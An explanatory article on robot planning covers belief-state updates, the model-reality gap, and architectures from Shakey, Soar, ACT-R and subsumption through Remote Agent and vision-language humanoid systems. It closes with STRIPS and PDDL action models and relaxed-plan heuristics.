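# Cognitive Architectures for Robot Planning, and the Gap Between Planning Models and What Robots Do

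## How a robot turns a goal into action

Robot planning means choosing what a robot should do before it does it. An autonomous robot has a goal, sensors and motors, and no person steers each movement. To choose an action, it needs a model that predicts the action's effects. The model may be a set of hand-written rules, a physics simulator, a neural network, or what a large language model has learned from text and images about places such as kitchens. A planner is a program that uses this model to search for actions that should reach the goal. A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure around the planner that connects the robot's perception, memory, decision-making, learning and action.

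No planner's model is complete. The model-reality gap is the difference between what the model predicts and what happens when the robot acts.

A household errand illustrates most of the problem of turning a goal into action. If a person asks a wheeled robot with one arm to bring a mug from a table to a kitchen counter, the robot has to find the mug, drive to the table, grasp and lift the mug, carry it to the kitchen, and set it down.

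### States, actions, plans and policies

A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters to the task, such as where the robot is, where the mug is, whether the gripper is holding it, and whether the kitchen door is open. An action is something the robot can do that may change the state. A goal is a condition that a state can satisfy. Many states satisfy the goal "the mug is on the counter" because it doesn't specify other details, such as which way the handle points.

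*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard mathematical model. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For a grasp, T might assign 0.95 to "mug in the gripper" and divide the rest between "mug still on the table" and "mug on the floor". A reward function replaces the goal, and the robot tries to maximize its expected reward over time. This lets a designer weigh a quick delivery against the risk of a spill.

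"Plan" is a looser term. In *Planning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, LaValle (2006) notes that roboticists traditionally used it for problems like moving a piano through a house without hitting the walls, while AI researchers used it for problems like solving a puzzle or stacking blocks. The mug errand involves both kinds of problem, since the robot has to order its steps and find a path for its arm. In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions. When future states are unpredictable, LaValle says a plan can also be a function that gives an action for every state the robot might be in.

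Control theorists call such a function a policy. In research on learned robot control, a policy is a rule or trained network that maps what the robot observes directly to its next action. For the mug errand, a planner produces "drive to the table, grasp the mug, drive to the counter" before the robot moves, while a policy repeatedly takes in the current camera image and outputs the next small movement. The policy need not contain a list of steps.

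All of this would be easier if the robot could see the state. Usually it can't, and the name for that is partial observability. The mug may stand behind a cereal box. The robot of Kaelbling and colleagues drives around an office building, sometimes overshoots its turns, and sometimes gets the same sensor reading from a corridor as from a corner. Their remedy is a belief state, which is a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action a and observation o, the robot updates its belief b:

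b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of reaching the new state s′ after the action, given the old belief. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o, and the denominator makes the updated probabilities add up to one.

The worked example is a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a move would take it off the end of the row, it stays put. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the three identical cells. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so its belief becomes 10% for the first cell and 45% each for the second and fourth. It moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, and its belief that it is in the fourth cell rises to about 74%. The robot now has a fair idea of where it is,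 although its only observations have been of identical cells.

The same reasoning applies to the mug. Suppose the robot starts 80% confident that the mug is on the table, and its camera misses a mug in plain view one time in ten. One look at an apparently empty table should cut that confidence to about 29%, at which point it is reasonable either to search elsewhere or to look again. In this framework, a second look is an action like any other, and the robot weighs the time it takes against the information it provides.

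### Open and closed loops

A robot executes a plan open-loop when it carries out the actions without using anything it observes along the way, and closed-loop when new observations affect what it does next. For example, a robot grasping a mug open-loop sends its gripper to the coordinates where the mug stood a moment ago, while a robot doing so closed-loop keeps tracking the handle and corrects its approach.

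LaValle argues that most physical tasks need some feedback because nobody can predict future states exactly. To provide it, a designer can model the uncertainty explicitly and plan around it, as Kaelbling and colleagues do. Alternatively, the designer can plan as if every action had a predictable result but prepare an action for every state, so that the robot has a suitable action if it drifts off course. LaValle defends this second, simpler method because explicit models of uncertainty are hard to build and introduce their own errors, and because control engineers have used plain feedback with great success for about a century.

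A robot can be closed-loop at one level and open-loop at another. Nearly every arm has a controller, a low-level program that reads the joint angles many times a second and corrects them. The task as a whole can still run open-loop, in which case the gripper may move precisely to its planned position even though the mug it is meant to pick up is not there.

### Sense, plan, act: the example of Shakey

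The classic way to use feedback throughout a whole task is the sense-plan-act cycle. The robot reads its sensors and updates its model of the world, a planner works out the next actions from the model, the robot acts, and the cycle starts again. This was the dominant way to control robots until the mid-1980s.

The first full example was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972 and which the Computer History Museum describes as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey was a motorised cart with a television camera, an optical range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and it exchanged data by radio with large stationary computers. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports. The robot's model of the world was a list of logical statements about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot itself, with about 170 statements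 at the start of the main demonstration. A planner, STRIPS, put actions in sequence, such as going to a door or pushing a box, and a separate program, PLANEX, supervised their execution.

In that demonstration, a person types an instruction to block a particular doorway with a particular box. STRIPS produces a five-step plan: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and block the doorway. Partway through, the experimenters put a box that is not in the model in front of the second door. A vision routine finds the path blocked. Another routine measures the new box and adds it to the model, along with the assumption ("perhaps optimistically", in the report's words) that the robot can push it. PLANEX then finds a route through another room that fits the same general plan, and the robot finishes the job. The report describes the experiment before it was run, and Nilsson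 adds that SRI later carried it out and filmed it.

Shakey's model also included an estimate of how far off the robot's recorded position might be. Software increased the estimate after every movement. Once it passed a set tolerance, the robot took a picture of a known landmark, such as a doorjamb, calculated its actual position, and reset the estimate. The SRI team expected actions chosen from incorrect information to be inappropriate most of the time. They also noticed that taking the wrong action often exposes the mistake, typically when the robot bumps into something.

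SRI had deliberately kept the gap small by preparing the room in a way nobody would prepare a kitchen. The objects were plain blocks and wedges painted a uniform red, grey or white, the floor had no markings that the camera could pick up, and evenly spaced ceiling lights almost eliminated shadows.

### Three parts of the gap

Suppose the robot reaches for the mug and comes away with an empty gripper. The cause could lie in any of three places.

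- State error: the mug is not where the robot's estimate puts it. Somebody moved it a hand's width after the robot last looked.
- Prediction error: the mug is in the right place and the gripper goes exactly where the plan sent it, but the mug slips out. The model wrongly predicted that the grasp would hold, perhaps because it takes no account of how slippery glazed ceramic is.
- Execution error: the estimate is right, and the planned grasp would have held, but the gripper closes a few millimetres to one side and knocks the mug over.

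Let s be the true state, ŝ the robot's estimate of it, a the planned movement, and a′ the movement the arm makes. The model predicts M(ŝ, a), but the actual outcome is F(s, a′). The difference between them has three parts. The state error is the difference between M(ŝ, a) and M(s, a), the prediction error is the difference between M(s, a) and F(s, a), and the execution error is the difference between F(s, a) and F(s, a′).

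Errors in different parts of a robot can cancel out. If the camera locates the mug 5 mm too far left and the arm closes 5 mm to the right of its target, the grasp still works. A successful grasp therefore doesn't prove that the model, the camera and the arm are all accurate.

Whether a failure is a prediction error or an execution error depends on whether the model includes the controller. A robot's fingers might close 3 mm off the planned path and miss the mug. If the planner's action is the path itself, and the model covers only what that path does to the mug, the miss is an execution error. If the action is the command "grasp the mug", and the model covers everything that follows from the command, including what the controller does, the miss is a prediction error because the model should have included that possibility. The classification also depends on what designers include in the state.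 If they include the mug's slipperiness, the slipping mug becomes a state error too.

Published failure counts often group failures by stage of the job instead of by type of error. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed 21% of 81 failed attempts at simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 to task planning, 26% to navigation and to where the robot's base stopped, and 53% to manipulation. The manipulation failures include both wrong estimates of where the target is, which are state errors, and misaligned grippers, which are mostly execution errors.

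### How small failure rates add up

Suppose the mug errand has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes that the steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, and that the robot can't recover from a failed step, so the first failure ends the attempt.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
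|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

To finish a ten-step task 95% of the time under the same assumptions, a robot needs about 99.5% on every step.

Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can help or hurt. If a loose camera mount ruins 5% of runs from start to finish and nothing else fails, every step has a 95% success rate, and so does the whole errand. Dependence can also hurt. *MoMaStage* (2026), a paper on planning for mobile robots with arms, points out that a skill can succeed and still end in a state that doesn't meet the preconditions of the next skill. For example, a robot may drive to the table, which counts as a success, but stop where its arm can't reach the mug.

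Wang and colleagues compared the simple formula with their robot's performance. Their learned policy succeeded on 80% of single household tasks. They then gave the robot 20 longer tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks each, with a language model choosing the next subtask. If each step succeeded independently 80% of the time, the average success rate would be 41%, but the system achieved 19%. It succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks, compared with the formula's 50%, and 11% of the longer ones, compared with 25%. The system could retry failed steps, which should have put it above the formula. Some of the shortfall may be because the subtasks in long tasks are harder than the single tasks behind the 80% figure. But dependence between steps seems to explain a large part of it, because the most effective single repair was to check whether the robot was within reach of its target and move it if not, which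 raised success from 29% to 40%. With all the repairs, the same policy reached 47%, slightly better than the formula.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark that adds subgoals one at a time within the same scene, shows a steeper drop. Learned policies that received the whole instruction at once completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% with two and none with five. If each subgoal independently had an 85.4% chance of success, the policies would complete 73% of tasks with two subgoals and 45% with five, so compounding can't be the main cause of the drop. The policies learned from short demonstrations, which contained nothing like a long instruction. One remedy was to have a vision-language model, a general model that takes in text and images and produces text, give the policy one subgoal at a time and check each result. Success was then 80.2% with one subgoal and 58.4% with two, close to what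 compounding predicts, but only 8.3% with five. The best system on the benchmark, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picks robot commands one by one, succeeded about 62% of the time but took considerable time and money to run.

### When nobody is there to notice

The no-recovery assumption doesn't hold when a person is in the room, because they can help the robot recover without any extra engineering. Somebody who sees the mug on the floor can stop the robot, pick the mug up and tell the robot to try again, so the failed step causes only a minute's delay. Without that person, a robot that attempts the ten-step errand ten times a day and completes it 60% of the time leaves about four errands unfinished every day, and it has to detect those failures itself.

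The end of an action is poor evidence that the action worked. Shakey's software marked a movement as "settled" once it was over, and Nilsson reprints the programmers' warning that a roll across the floor also settles when the robot hits an obstacle halfway. Some of the systems in *LADDER* don't check results, so they go on to the next subgoal whether or not the last one succeeded.

If a robot built that way misses the mug, it still drives to the kitchen, opens its gripper over the counter and records the mug as delivered. An execution error of a few millimetres has become a state error in the robot's memory, and the robot begins its next errand with that incorrect record. If that errand is to fill the mug with coffee, and the robot doesn't look for the mug first, it will pour the coffee onto the counter.

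## Cognitive architectures that connect perception, memory, planning and control

If a robot has wrongly recorded a mug as delivered, its planner won't detect the mistake because it relies on that record. Another part of the robot has to correct the record, and its ability to do so depends on how the parts are connected. A cognitive architecture defines these connections once for many tasks, and a designer adds the knowledge needed for each new task.

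### Soar: planning when the rules run out

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. It stores skills as if-then rules and represents the current situation in working memory as a set of symbolic statements, such as "the gripper holds the mug". *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a decision cycle with five phases: input, elaboration, selection, application and output.

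Suppose the one-armed robot has just picked up the mug. Two routes lead to the kitchen, one through a hall with a closed door and the other through the dining room.

In the input phase, sensor data enters working memory. In the elaboration phase, every rule that matches the situation fires, many in parallel. Some rules draw simple conclusions, such as Laird's example, which marks any object within 8 inches as close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, Soar's term for actions of any size. Here one rule proposes going through the hall and another the dining room. Evaluation rules then compare the proposals and record preferences, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. Application rules turn that operator into a motor command, and the output phase sends it.

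This robot has no rule that compares the two routes, so the procedure can't choose between them. In Soar, this is an impasse. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace where the same decision cycle runs to choose a route. There the robot can use its internal models of the two operators to predict that the hall would leave it at a closed door with its only gripper full, while the dining room would get it to the kitchen. It records a preference for the dining room, which ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the rest of the substate.

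Soar has no separate planning module. It can use a substate for planning, among other things, while the main cycle keeps running. If a robot is comparing two routes and sees that a trolley now blocks the hall, the rule that proposed the hall stops matching. Soar withdraws that proposal, which leaves only one operator, so it no longer needs to compare the routes.

Soar also saves the result through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the new preference and collects the facts about the main situation that those rules tested. These become the conditions of a new rule: if the robot is holding something and the hall door is closed, prefer the dining room. The reasoning didn't depend on the object being a mug, so the rule also covers plates. The next time this situation comes up, the rule fires immediately and the robot doesn't plan.

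Laird says that the current version of chunking in Soar produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The rules can still be wrong if that reasoning used an inaccurate model. For example, a robot may predict that a swing door blocks a hall when the door would open if nudged. The new rule then repeats the error on every later trip, without the planning steps that would have shown an engineer where it came from.

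Soar is unusually easy to inspect. An engineer can read the contents of working memory, the proposed operators and the preferences that decided between them, but will find it harder to tell whether the statements in working memory are true. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, who built a rival architecture, point out in *HARMONIC* (2025) that Soar needs a lot of custom engineering to turn sensor data into symbols. If that software reports "the gripper holds the mug" when the gripper is empty, all the reasoning that follows can be useless even if it contains no errors.

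When the same operator stays selected for several cycles, Soar treats it as an impasse. According to Laird, this usually means that the robot lacks the knowledge to carry out the operator, but it also happens when an action takes a while, and then the usual response is to wait. A gripper that is still closing can therefore produce the same impasse as one that has jammed, unless the designer has written rules to tell them apart.

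### ACT-R, and a robot that remembered its collisions

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, is mainly a tool for modelling human thought. It has separate modules for the current goal, memory, vision and hand movement. As *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) explains, each module connects to the rest through buffers, and a buffer holds at most one chunk, a small record. (In Soar, a chunk is a rule.) ACT-R's rules can read only what is in the buffers. A fact in long-term memory, such as that the hall door is closed, has no effect until a rule requests it.

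ACT-R also fires only one rule at a time. *Xapagy* (2011), a paper on another architecture, traces this restriction to a theory that human thought has a serial bottleneck. When several rules match, ACT-R compares their utilities, numbers that depend partly on how well each rule has worked before. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes this as separating whether a rule applies from whether it is desirable.

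On the mug errand, both route rules would match, and the one with the higher utility would normally fire. There would be no impasse, and no look-ahead unless the designer had written rules for it. This is quick, but a utility is harder to interpret than a Soar preference. If the hall route's utility has dropped after some bad trips, an engineer can't tell from the number whether the door was closed or the wheels slipped.

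The difference between those two explanations caused trouble in a 2026 experiment. In *Adding a Cognitive Architecture to ROS 2 for Interactive Task Learning*, Lopitz, Sievers and Russwinkel put an ACT-R model on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot. They expected ACT-R's own perception and motor modules to work poorly in real time, so they used ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, for sensing and driving. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, planned paths on a grid, and ACT-R supplied the memory.

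The grid contained solid obstacles and fake ones that the robot could drive through. All of them started out as "unknown". When the robot drove into an obstacle, ACT-R's memory recorded it as "solid" if the robot bumped into it and "passable" if the robot got through. After three collisions, the model switched to a cautious strategy that treated every unknown obstacle as solid. The robot had no further collisions, but its routes became longer. On the way back, it took shortcuts through the fake obstacles it had already identified.

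Lopitz and colleagues do not report how many runs they did or compare their robot with one that lacks ACT-R. The result shows that the mechanism works, but a short ordinary program could have kept the same list of obstacles and counted to three.

The ACT-R robot's software assumed that every move covered exactly 30 cm and every turn was exactly 90 or 180 degrees. But the wheels slipped, and the robot's true position drifted away from its position on the grid. It began to hit obstacles that its map placed elsewhere. The model stored some of these collisions in long-term memory as facts about the obstacles, so errors in execution became errors in its record of the world. The model had no way to represent error in the robot's position, although Shakey's software had kept a running estimate of its own position error half a century earlier.

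### Brooks's case against a central world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had warned about maps like this in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). One of his design principles was that absolute coordinates cause large cumulative errors. Another was that he would build no artificial environment for his robot, because a world built to match the models would hide their faults.

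Brooks mainly criticized the sense-plan-act chain, in which all information passes through a central world model on its way to the motors. The designer has to build every link before the robot can run at all, and changing one link can force changes in its neighbours. Sensor readings are noisy and often contradict each other, so a model that has to reconcile all of them is a weak point. Brooks suggested that only the most reliable readings, if any, should go into a central representation. Other parts of the robot could still use the rest directly.

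His alternative was the subsumption architecture, a stack of layers that each connect sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects. In his implementation, it treats each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance and moves the robot according to the sum of the forces. The next layer makes the robot wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places that look reachable. A higher layer takes control by suppressing signals inside a lower one and substituting its own. The lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the higher one fails to produce a command in time. The layers consist of small, simple machines that send each other messages and share no memory.

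Brooks's list of levels also includes building maps and making plans, so he was not against models as such. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective named after one of his papers, quotes his later complaint that critics had taken him to be advocating no representation at all.

Subsumption did very well at first. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that subsumption robots were moving quickly around the lab while sense-plan-act robots were still computing their plans. The high point was Herbert, a robot built to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. But Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake, and no later subsumption robot had matched it.

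One explanation, which Gat quotes from two engineers who tried the method, is that the higher layers interfere with the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can mean redesigning the whole controller. The controller has no map that could be false, but its errors are hard to find because it also has no plan for an engineer to read, and a fault may exist only in the way two layers interact.

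### Three layers, sorted by what they remember

A purely reactive robot stores nothing, so it may drive into a wall that its sensors stop detecting. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, which makes the wall disappear from the readings. A robot with a memory would still have a record of the wall from a moment earlier, though that record could be wrong.

By the early 1990s at least three research groups had arrived at similar compromises, more or less independently. Gat, who led one of them, explains the design by the kind of information each layer stores:

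- The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing. Anything it does store should expire after a fixed time, which limits how long a false record can cause trouble.
- The sequencer, or executive, stores what has happened so far and uses it to choose which loop should run next.
- The deliberator, or planner, makes predictions about the future. Its searches are slow, and the executive may switch loops several times before a search finishes.

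Gat also requires the controller's routines to "fail cognizantly", which means detecting their own failures. Programmers can write a grasping routine that detects when it has missed the mug, so that the executive can respond, even though they can't write one that never misses.

His example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across that competed in a 1993 contest to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map but not its position on it. Its controller found a wall, and its executive confirmed that it was a wall by following it for two metres. The executive then recorded the robot's sequence of turns, and the deliberator compared the sequence with the shapes on the map until only one place fitted. Alfred was the only robot to finish the event, although it had no sensor for coffeepots and somebody had to tell it when it was near one. One person had written the contest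 code in three days, and its planner was a simple exhaustive search.

The three-layer design lets an engineer separately check what outcome the planner predicted, which action the executive selected, and what result the controller reported. Its weak point is that the upper layers rely on the controller's report. If a routine misses a mug and doesn't detect the miss, those layers have no indication that the grasp failed.

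### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave a system of this general kind, Remote Agent, control of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to test new technology. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the Remote Agent's main parts. A planner produced a flexible schedule of activities. An executive broke these down into commands, which the spacecraft's ordinary flight software carried out, and monitored the results. A diagnosis module, Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings to infer the hardware's state, and suggested repairs. If the executive couldn't repair a plan, it put the spacecraft in a safe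 state and requested a new plan. The flight tests included simulated faults, such as a camera switch stuck in the on position.

The two-day test began on a Monday morning. Telemetry soon showed the planner's search taking a different path from the one it had taken on the ground, which worried the team. They later traced this to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the test computer, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

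At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't ordered the ion engine to stop when it should have. Two of the executive's threads, or concurrent strands of code, had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was a missing critical section, a stretch of code that other threads are not allowed to interrupt.

Two years earlier, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error with exactly the same structure in another part of the executive, which they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A thread checked for new events, found none, and went to sleep. If an event arrived between those two steps, the thread missed it and stayed asleep. They had found the error with a model checker, a program that works through every possible ordering of events in a simplified version of the code. Ordinary testing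 was much less likely to find it. The deadlock hadn't appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests, and Nayak and colleagues say the same race between threads had resolved correctly thousands of times on the ground.

The engineers found the cause by Tuesday evening, partly by sending low-level commands through the executive to query its state. They wrote a patch, but mission managers judged that it had not been tested enough to send. On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour test with the bug still in place. This time, a piece of supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

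Remote Agent's deadlock came from the timing of the code that executed the plan, so an engineer could not have found it by reading the plan. Explicit models made the system's decisions readable, but they did not protect against a bug in the software that connected the models.

### System 2, System 1, System 0

Many humanoid robots now have three layers again, but neural networks have replaced most of the hand-written code. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version. System 2 is a vision-language model that works out what to do. System 1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces movement commands. System 0 is a controller that coordinates the whole body and keeps the robot upright. The first two names come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

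A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Its designers typically start from a vision-language model, add a network that outputs actions, and train the result on recordings of robots doing tasks. Collecting these recordings is slow. A student team at Carnegie Mellon recorded more than 150 demonstrations for a single task, with a person steering a humanoid's upper body through a virtual-reality headset (CMU Robotics Institute, *System Implementation*).

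Speed is the reason for the split. According to Figure AI's *Helix*, vision-language models are general but slow, while the policies that control robots from camera images are fast but not general. Figure AI, an American humanoid robot company, released the original Helix in February 2025. Its System 2 ran 7 to 9 times a second and its System 1 ran 200 times a second, so System 1 issued about 25 commands for each update from System 2. The newer Helix 02 adds a System 0 that runs 1,000 times a second.

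System 1 can correct a reach while System 2 is still processing the previous image, which is what Gat wanted from a controller. The design differs from his mainly in what passes between the layers. Alfred's executive selected a routine by name, whereas in the Carnegie Mellon robot, which uses Nvidia's GR00T model, System 2 passes System 1 a vector, a list of numbers that has meaning only for the trained network that receives it. If the robot reaches for the sugar bowl instead of the mug, an engineer can't read the vector to tell whether System 2 picked the wrong object or System 1 went to the wrong place. State errors and prediction errors mix inside the networks, and often the robot's movement is the only visible evidence of either.

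### HomeBody: a vision-language model without the VLA

Huh and colleagues ask whether a robot still needs a vision-language-action model (VLA) now that vision-language models are so capable. Their system, HomeBody, lets a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, directly call motor skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The skills include navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. Every skill accepts a target and returns a result in the same format, so the model can combine skills as it goes and change its next decision if one fails.

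The other main component is a persistent spatial memory. The robot first explores the room and collects video, laser scans and the positions it has visited. GPT Astra uses these to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the room that includes places the robot can't currently see. In one demonstration, a person asks the robot to get medicine they have forgotten, which is out of sight. HomeBody uses its stored images to find the right drawer, walks over, opens it and hands the person the medicine. In another, it gathers coffee bags and throws away spoiled cartons over several trips across the kitchen. The system had no training data from that kitchen, and nobody trained a new policy for it.

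Two tasks in one kitchen are too few to show how often HomeBody fails, but they do show that removing the VLA makes the robot's actions easier to follow. Each step is a named skill with a target and a reported result, so an engineer can see that the model selected the drawer on the left and that the skill reported success. The engineer still can't see why the model chose that drawer, and would have to compare the digital twin with the room to find any mistakes the model made while building it.

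The twin can also become outdated, which is the problem that bothered Brooks. If somebody moves the medicine after the robot has explored, the robot will rely on its memory and go to the wrong drawer. New camera images can correct the memory, but only after the robot has walked over and looked.

### Explicit knowledge or general trained models

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's knowledge people should write down. Oruganti and colleagues want the high-level part to be explicit. Their architecture, HARMONIC, has a strategic layer that reasons with structured concepts and a tactical layer of behaviour trees, which are hand-designed branching programs that check safety conditions first. In their main demonstration, a ship's mechanic tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot searches its stored knowledge, finds two possible causes, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat,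 and gives each a probability of 0.5. When the mechanic asks for a new thermostat, the robot detects that it lacks some details it needs and asks for them before it starts looking. People can follow this on a screen that shows the robot's agenda and its reasoning in English.

They argue that trained models can't offer this, because VLAs are opaque and need a lot of expensive data, and their hallucinations can become robot movements. They grant that VLAs, unlike language models alone, learn from training what is physically feasible.

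Sridharan's 2025 essay *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* argues that robots have to act in situations nobody anticipated, with limited computing power, and revise what they know as they go. He considers large trained models a poor match for these demands because they need enormous resources, learn in big batches and can behave arbitrarily when something is truly new. He would keep them as one tool among several. In one of his group's systems, a language model predicts which household tasks are likely to come next, and a conventional planner works out the actions. In another, software agents needed 5,000 training examples to learn to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, while he says competing methods needed several hundred thousand.

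One argument for trained models is that they reduce the amount of code people have to write. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that System 0, which the company trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, replaced 109,504 lines of C++. Hand-made divisions between modules can also be wrong, because lifting something shifts a humanoid's balance and stepping changes its reach. Traditional systems therefore walk, stop, steady themselves and then grasp. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* explains that Helix 02 instead controls the whole body at once, and that Figure demonstrated it in a four-minute kitchen task.

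These arguments are partly about different layers. Figure's best evidence concerns balance and movement, where few people would want to read the reasoning, while HARMONIC's evidence concerns diagnosis and conversation. The arguments do conflict over how robots should choose actions, and the evidence for explicit knowledge at that level is limited. Oruganti and colleagues evaluated HARMONIC only qualitatively, and they name the work of building its knowledge as its main limitation. Sridharan's evidence that language models plan badly comes from papers published in 2023 and 2024, before models like the one in HomeBody. A general-purpose model has since achieved the best result on *LADDER*.

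The argument about transparency is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. But HomeBody suggests that a robot can have readable steps without hand-written knowledge if its parts exchange named actions and results. Readable reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct picture of the world. In the thermostat demonstration, Oruganti and colleagues simplified recognition by putting QR codes on the objects, each linked to a description of the object's features. If a part had the wrong code, HARMONIC could show every step of its reasoning and still bring the mechanic the wrong thermostat.

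## Planning with hand-written action models

A robot that brings the wrong thermostat because of a wrong label has reasoned correctly from a false statement. Symbolic planners can fail in the same way, and they are simple enough that we can see exactly where the false statement enters. They search for a plan using an action model, a hand-written description of when the robot can take an action and what the action changes. Most still describe actions much as STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey, did.

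### What a STRIPS action contains

In STRIPS planning, a state is a set of facts, such as "the mug is on the table", and the planner treats any fact outside the set as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can take it. It also has an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the new state is:

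s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The planner removes the facts on the action's delete list from the old state, then adds the facts on its add list. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, use this order, while Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, add first and then delete. The order matters only when a fact is on both lists. For example, driving from the table to the table both deletes and adds "robot at the table". Deleting first leaves the robot at the table, while adding first leaves it with no location in the new state.

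*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) allowed a precondition to be any logical formula and used a theorem prover to check whether it followed from the robot's world model. Later planners mostly dropped the theorem prover but kept the lists of facts that each action adds and deletes.

The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee created for a 1998 competition so that different planners could attempt the same problems. According to the manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the language should express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice about which action to use when. The pick-up action for the mug errand could look like this:

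```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?m - mug ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p)
                     (mug-at ?m ?p)
                     (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?m)
               (not (mug-at ?m ?p))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, which the planner replaces with particular mugs and places. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the designer writes "not" in front of a fact that the action makes false.

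The errand needs two more actions. "Drive" changes the robot's location, and "put down" leaves the mug wherever the robot is and empties the gripper. If the robot starts in the hall and the goal is "mug at the counter", a four-step plan works:

| Action | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | robot in hall, mug at table, gripper empty |
| Drive from hall to table | robot in hall | robot at table | robot at table, mug at table, gripper empty |
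| Pick up mug | mug at table, gripper empty | holding mug | robot at table, holding mug |
| Drive from table to counter | robot at table | robot at counter | robot at counter, holding mug |
| Put down mug | holding mug | mug at counter, gripper empty | robot at counter, mug at counter, gripper empty |

Nilsson and Fikes carefully distinguished an operator, which edits a list of facts during planning, from the routine that makes the robot move. Nothing in the table describes physical movement. Programmers usually write operators and routines separately, so the two may not match, although in some later systems the planner and the controller share code.

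### Searching for a plan

A forward search starts from the initial state, tries every action whose preconditions hold, and does the same from each resulting state until it reaches the goal. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, so the planner needs a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal.

One very successful heuristic comes from a deliberately false version of the problem, in which actions add facts but never delete them. In this relaxed problem, a robot that drives from the hall to the table is also still in the hall, and no action can undo what another has achieved.

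In the mug errand, the robot starts in the hall, with the mug on the table and the gripper empty. In the first round it can drive to the table and to the counter. Because the calculation ignores deletions, the robot then counts as being in all three places. In the second round it can pick up the mug, because it is at the table. In the third round it can put the mug on the counter, because it is holding the mug and is at the counter. Working backwards from the goal, the planner finds that it needs two drives, one pick-up and one put-down. The estimate is therefore 4, which in this case is the true number of steps.

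The estimate can also be too low. If the robot has to finish in the hall, the real plan needs a fifth step, but the estimate stays at 4 because the relaxed problem still counts the robot as being in the hall after it drives away. The relaxation can also make a useless move look as good as a useful one. If the robot drives to the table first, the estimate falls to 3, which is correct. If it drives straight to the counter with an empty gripper, the estimate also falls to 3, although the robot still needs four more steps. A planner that follows the lowest estimate may therefore send the robot to the counter unnecessarily.

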